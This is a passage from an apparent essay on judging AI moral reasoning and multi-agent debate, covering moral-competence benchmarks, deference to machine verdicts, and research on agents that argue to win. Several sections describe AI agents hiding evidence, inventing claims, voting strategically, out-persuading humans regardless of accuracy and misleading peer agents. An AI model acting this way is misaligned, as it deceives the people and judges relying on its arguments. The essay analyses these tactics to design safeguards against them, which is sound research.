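Researchers who test moral judgment usually need something to compare it with. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts.

| What the papers measured | Papers | Share |
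|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |

Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so a reference standard has to combine conflicting opinions. Different ways of combining them give different standards, and as List and Pettit showed, the combined opinions can contradict one another. Snoswell and colleagues propose instead that a model should be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect each other to be. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, and treats similar cases alike, and any mistakes it makes are understandable. Others can then predict its behaviour and cooperate with it.

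A realist can accept this as practical advice without giving up on moral truth. Reasonable geologists once disagreed about whether continents move, but there was still a fact of the matter. Snoswell and colleagues mostly argue that moral truth can't be used as a test, which is compatible with its existence. Their alternative also needs a partial answer key, because somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, though this is much easier than picking the best one. Nearly everyone would reject a smart home that locked the teenager in his room. But all three options being debated are probably acceptable, so the test can rule out a bad procedure but can't show that a good procedure picked the right winner.

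A stricter test compares reasons as well as verdicts. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the three strongest models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the cases, but the principles that models and people chose to explain why an act was wrong overlapped by only 0.35 on average. Two people overlapped by just 0.42, so most of the shortfall from full overlap is ordinary human disagreement. A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict, and none of the papers in the survey checked this.

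A designer can test parts of the procedure even when the dilemma has no answer key. Factual and legal premises have answers, so the designer can check whether the procedure gets them right. The designer can also try easy cases, such as Plato's weapon, where almost everyone accepts the same answer. A procedure that gets these wrong shouldn't be trusted on hard cases. A third test is to insert an argument with a known flaw and see whether it wins. Passing all these tests would be some evidence that the procedure is accurate on a dilemma, but weaker evidence than it looks, because shared moral biases may appear only where the reasons are closely balanced.

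### Deferring to a verdict

Even if a procedure passes every test, some philosophers would object to someone who simply adopts its verdicts. It seems fine to believe that a bridge is safe because an engineer says so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend says so. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that a person who defers in this way lacks moral understanding. Understanding why an act is wrong lets a person explain it and apply the same reasons to new cases, which someone who has only a correct verdict can't do. For example, parents who let the smart home decide what to do about the marijuana would not know what to do if they later found their child drinking.

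Defenders can reply that doing the right thing sometimes matters more than understanding why it is right. If a wrong decision would seriously harm the teenager, parents who doubt their own judgment have good reason to follow a more reliable one, much as a doctor might follow an ethics committee. People also defer on moral matters more often than critics suggest, for example to friends who have been through a similar situation.

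Another reply is that debates give the parents arguments as well as a verdict, and the parents can read those arguments, learn from them and reject them. This works best if the home presents the debate before it acts and lets the parents decide. The parents also need to read critically, and some evidence suggests that people may not notice how much they rely on a machine's judgment. In *A moral Turing test*, participants preferred AI judgments more strongly in more complex scenarios, largely without being aware of it, and they agreed more with justifications they believed came from a human.

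The objection's seriousness depends on what makes a moral answer right. For a realist, parents who defer to an accurate system still do the right thing, but without understanding why it is right. The loss is greater for a follower of Habermas, because a norm gets its authority from the agreement of the people it affects, and parents who accept a verdict without weighing the reasons haven't taken part in any discussion.

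## Agents that argue to win

Parents who read the debate before deciding still depend on what the agents include in it. An agent defending a side may have instructions to win, or its designer may have trained it by rewarding wins. Such training reinforces whatever the agent did before it won. If the agent left out an awkward fact and the judge sided with it, it becomes more likely to leave out such facts again, even though nobody meant to teach it that.

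In the smart home, the family's agent could withhold the fact that the smoking is recreational, invent a prescription, or exaggerate, for example by claiming that a police visit would certainly ruin the teenager's life. Whether such tactics work depends on how the system picks the winner.

### Hiding an argument from the graph

Suppose only the family's agent knows why the teenager smokes, so only it can supply observation E. If it discloses E, the democratic rule with legality ranked first leads the home to call the police. If it withholds E, nothing counters D, the teenager's medical-use argument. D then defeats the law's argument B, the arguments against calling (A and C) stand, and the home does not call the police. By withholding E, the agent has changed the verdict, arguably without a false statement, because the teenager claims only what follows if the purpose is medical.

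Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, asked when agents have no reason to do this. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a good collective result. Each agent has a private set of arguments it can make. All the agents disclose some or all of their arguments at the same time, and a program computes the grounded extension of everything disclosed. Each agent wants as many of its arguments as possible to be accepted. Rahwan and Larson compare this to a political campaign, where a candidate loses face when an argument fails.

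An agent could manipulate the debate by inventing arguments or by hiding them. To rule out invention, the analysis assumes a verifier that can check whether an agent could really make an argument. The verifier expels any agent caught inventing one, much as a court disregards all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. Hiding is harder to prevent, since an outsider can rarely tell that an agent has withheld an argument.

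In the smart home, the incentive to hide E depends on who holds it. Suppose the family's agent has A and D, the manufacturer's has C, the law's has B, and one of the three also has E. If the other two disclose everything, the agent that holds E gets these results:

| Who holds E | Own arguments accepted if it discloses E | Own arguments accepted if it hides E |
|---|---|---|
| Family's agent | E | A and D |
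| Manufacturer's agent | E | C |
| Law's agent | E | None |

The family's agent gains by hiding E, the manufacturer's breaks even, and the law's loses.

Rahwan and Larson prove that if no agent's own arguments attack each other, directly or indirectly, every agent does best by disclosing all its arguments, whatever the others do. An indirect attack is a chain with an odd number of attacks. E attacks D, D attacks B, and B attacks C, so E indirectly attacks C. The chain from E to B has only two attacks, so E defends B. The condition therefore holds if the law's agent has E, but not if either of the others does. The proof uses the fact that a new argument can remove an accepted one only by attacking it directly or indirectly. If an agent's arguments don't attack each other in either way, disclosing one more never makes the program reject another of them that it would otherwise accept.

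They also state the converse, that honesty is guaranteed only if the condition holds. Their proof uses a single graph in which an agent gains by hiding an argument, so it shows only that the guarantee can fail without the condition. The manufacturer's agent is an exception, because it has no reason to hide E even though E indirectly attacks C. Hiding E would gain it one argument and lose it another.

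The manufacturer probably cares less about the number of accepted arguments than about keeping the police away from its customers. Hiding E then helps it, because C changes from undecided to accepted. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Fernando Tohmé, covers agents like this, which care about one "focal" argument, and agents that can lie. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, studies the same problem for preferred extensions, which Liao and colleagues use.

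Honest disclosure doesn't guarantee a decision either, since the grounded extension of all five arguments gives the home no instruction about the police.

### Voting for a second choice

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking, unless the voting rule lets one voter always decide the winner. Their theorem covers rules that accept any rankings, pick a single winner without using chance, and allow at least three options to win.

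In the smart home case, an agent can gain by voting dishonestly when the procedure counts first choices. If all three agents vote honestly, telling the police wins with 0.45, and the manufacturer's agent scores that result at 0. If that agent votes for telling the parents instead of its first choice, doing nothing, then telling the parents wins by 0.55 to 0.45, a result the agent scores at 7.

This false vote arguably improves the result, since telling the parents also wins the Borda count and both of its pairwise votes. Exaggerated scores can make the result worse. Telling the parents wins on the honest scores, but telling the police wins if every agent gives its favourite a 10 and everything else a 0. Telling the police then scores 4.5, telling the parents 3.5 and doing nothing 2.0.

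A false vote can also backfire. Under the Borda count, the law's agent might rank the leading option, telling the parents, last to lower its score. Doing nothing, the worst result for the law, would then win with 1.20 points against 0.90 for each of the others. To avoid such mistakes, an agent needs to know roughly how the others will vote. It can learn this from a debate before the vote, even if the ballot is secret, as it was in ADEPT.

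A designer can avoid the theorem if the options form a line and each stakeholder likes an option less the further it is from the stakeholder's favourite. The smart home's original rankings fit this pattern, with the options running from least to most police involvement. The designer can add up the weights of the declared favourites along this line and choose the option where the total first passes one half. Doing nothing has 0.20, and telling the parents brings the total to 0.55, so the home tells the parents. No agent can move this result closer to its own favourite by declaring a different one.

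The guarantee no longer holds if the manufacturer ranks telling the parents last, as it did in the earlier example of a voting cycle. If its agent then names telling the police as its favourite, the result changes from telling the parents to telling the police, which the manufacturer prefers under this ranking.

A lottery can also remove the incentive to vote falsely. If each agent's favourite wins with a probability equal to the agent's weight, a false vote only lowers that favourite's chance of winning. However, the home would then call the police 45% of the time, and letting the agents bargain over the lottery would bring back the threats described earlier.

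### Persuasion without being right

A judge can reject a weak argument that would count in a graph or a vote, but only if it recognises the weakness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models persuade people when nobody argues the other side. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The models shifted these ratings 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance. In another experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at increasing donations to a charity.

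The models' advantage seems to come from quantity. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People also hardly noticed falsehoods, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary accuracy experimentally, so these figures don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. But they give little reason to expect a human judge to filter out false claims unaided.

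Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading offers little protection in a debate, because the judge decides straight away.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two GPT-4o chatbots, one arguing from deontology and the other from utilitarianism. People's judgments shifted toward the theory their chatbot argued from. Two weeks later, the two groups still differed, though by less. The researchers had assigned the chatbots at random, so the direction of the shift depended on which chatbot people got, not on which theory was correct. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a judgment about a trolley-type dilemma after reading a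 model's counterarguments. The researchers didn't compare these with counterarguments from people, which might have had the same effect.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants a model's advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, but obviously absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues suggest that people accept moral advice that seems good enough. A judge who did the same would reject the worst arguments but would not reward an agent for making better ones.

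### What an opponent adds

None of those persuaders faced an opponent who could answer them. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) tested the effect of adding an opponent, using treatment decisions for patients with sepsis. A program acted as the judge and had to pick the better of two treatments after seeing only six of the 44 facts in a patient's record. Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that the treatment the clinician had given was the better one, and they chose the alternative at random.

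With six random facts, the judge was right 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to nearly 90% when an agent arguing for the clinician's treatment chose the facts. The researchers then trained adversaries to argue for the other treatment. Agents trained by arguing against copies of themselves (self-play) kept the judge's accuracy at about 85%. When an agent had trained without an opponent, its adversary brought accuracy down to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

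Part of this difference may come from the format. The self-play agents took turns with their adversaries, while the agent trained alone had to present all its facts first. The study was also about preferred actions in a series of medical decisions, not moral dilemmas. Both sides could read the whole record and choose which facts to show, but they could not invent any.

### One misleading agent in a group

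A misleading agent can also influence the other agents before any judging or voting. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer difficult mathematics questions, read one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds. Two agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, and the third varied. The table shows how often the honest agents' changes in the first exchange led to a wrong answer, and these agents' final accuracy.

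| Third agent | Changes that led to a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another honest Llama | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 71% |
| Misleading gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 22% |

The Llama agents changed their answers much more often with the misleading agent than with a third Llama, and their final accuracy fell by almost half. The first column shows almost none of this harm.

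An agent can check the answers to these questions by redoing the calculation. An honest agent facing a moral dilemma has no such check, so it may be easier to mislead, though this experiment can't show that.

### What each remedy assumes

Giving opposing agents the same evidence makes facts harder to hide, because a fact that hurts one side usually helps another. If the law's agent can read the smart home's sensor log, it can disclose E whatever the family's agent does. This assumes that someone on the panel benefits from disclosure. On a panel of just the family and the manufacturer, neither would have a reason to mention E. Sharing evidence can also raise moral problems. The family may object to letting an agent that argues on behalf of the police read a log from the teenager's bedroom, whatever it finds there.

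Penalties for refuted claims deter invention only if someone can identify false claims. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and a lie turns a certain loss into a win unless the judge detects it. If the judge detects the lie with probability q and imposes a penalty P, lying has an expected value of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × P.

Lying leaves an agent worse off on average if the penalty P is greater than (1 − q)/q, where q is the chance that the judge catches a lie. If the judge catches one lie in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the value of winning. A penalty this large might discourage agents from making true claims that they can't fully prove. It also doesn't stop them from hiding arguments, and it is hard to apply to claims such as "autonomy matters more than legality", which nobody can prove false as they could an invented prescription.

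Independent fact-finding keeps the agents from controlling the evidence. In the design by Liao and colleagues, E comes from the home's own observations and background knowledge, so no stakeholder can withhold it. But the fact-finder has to be neutral and look for the right facts. The manufacturer chooses the sensors and could leave out one that would distinguish medical from recreational use. Even with perfect sensors, the family and the law would still disagree about what the home should do.

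Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with elite debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching. When the models had to write messages of human length at human speed, their lead fell from 4.1 points to zero. The experiments imposed both limits together, so it is unclear which one mattered. Such limits reduce an agent's influence without favouring the side that is right. Two AI debaters are already equally fast, so the main benefit of limits for them is that the opponent can answer every claim and the judge can check more of them. But a length limit also gives an agent a good excuse for leaving out E.

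To limit style further, a separate model could rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain language, so that neither wins by sounding more confident. The judge would then depend on that model to preserve the meaning.

Using agents from different developers can help the honest agents resist a misleading one. Nilayam and colleagues looked at questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first. With two honest Llama agents and a misleading one, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 30.8% of these questions. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llama agents, this fell to 6.1%. However, the second figure includes gpt-oss-120b's own answers, and that model is probably better at mathematics than Llama. The improvement may therefore come from adding a stronger model rather than from mixing developers.

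The new agent may also be the misleading one. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely this would have to be before adding an outside model did more harm than good. On their measure of harmful changes, the probability would have to exceed about 98%. On final accuracy, an honest gpt-oss-120b adds 29 points and a misleading one subtracts 20, so the threshold is 29/49, or about 59%. That is still high, but a designer who suspects that a supplier has a stake in the verdict should use the lower figure. Even if the agents come from different companies, each still has a reason to hide whatever hurts its case if it is rewarded for winning.
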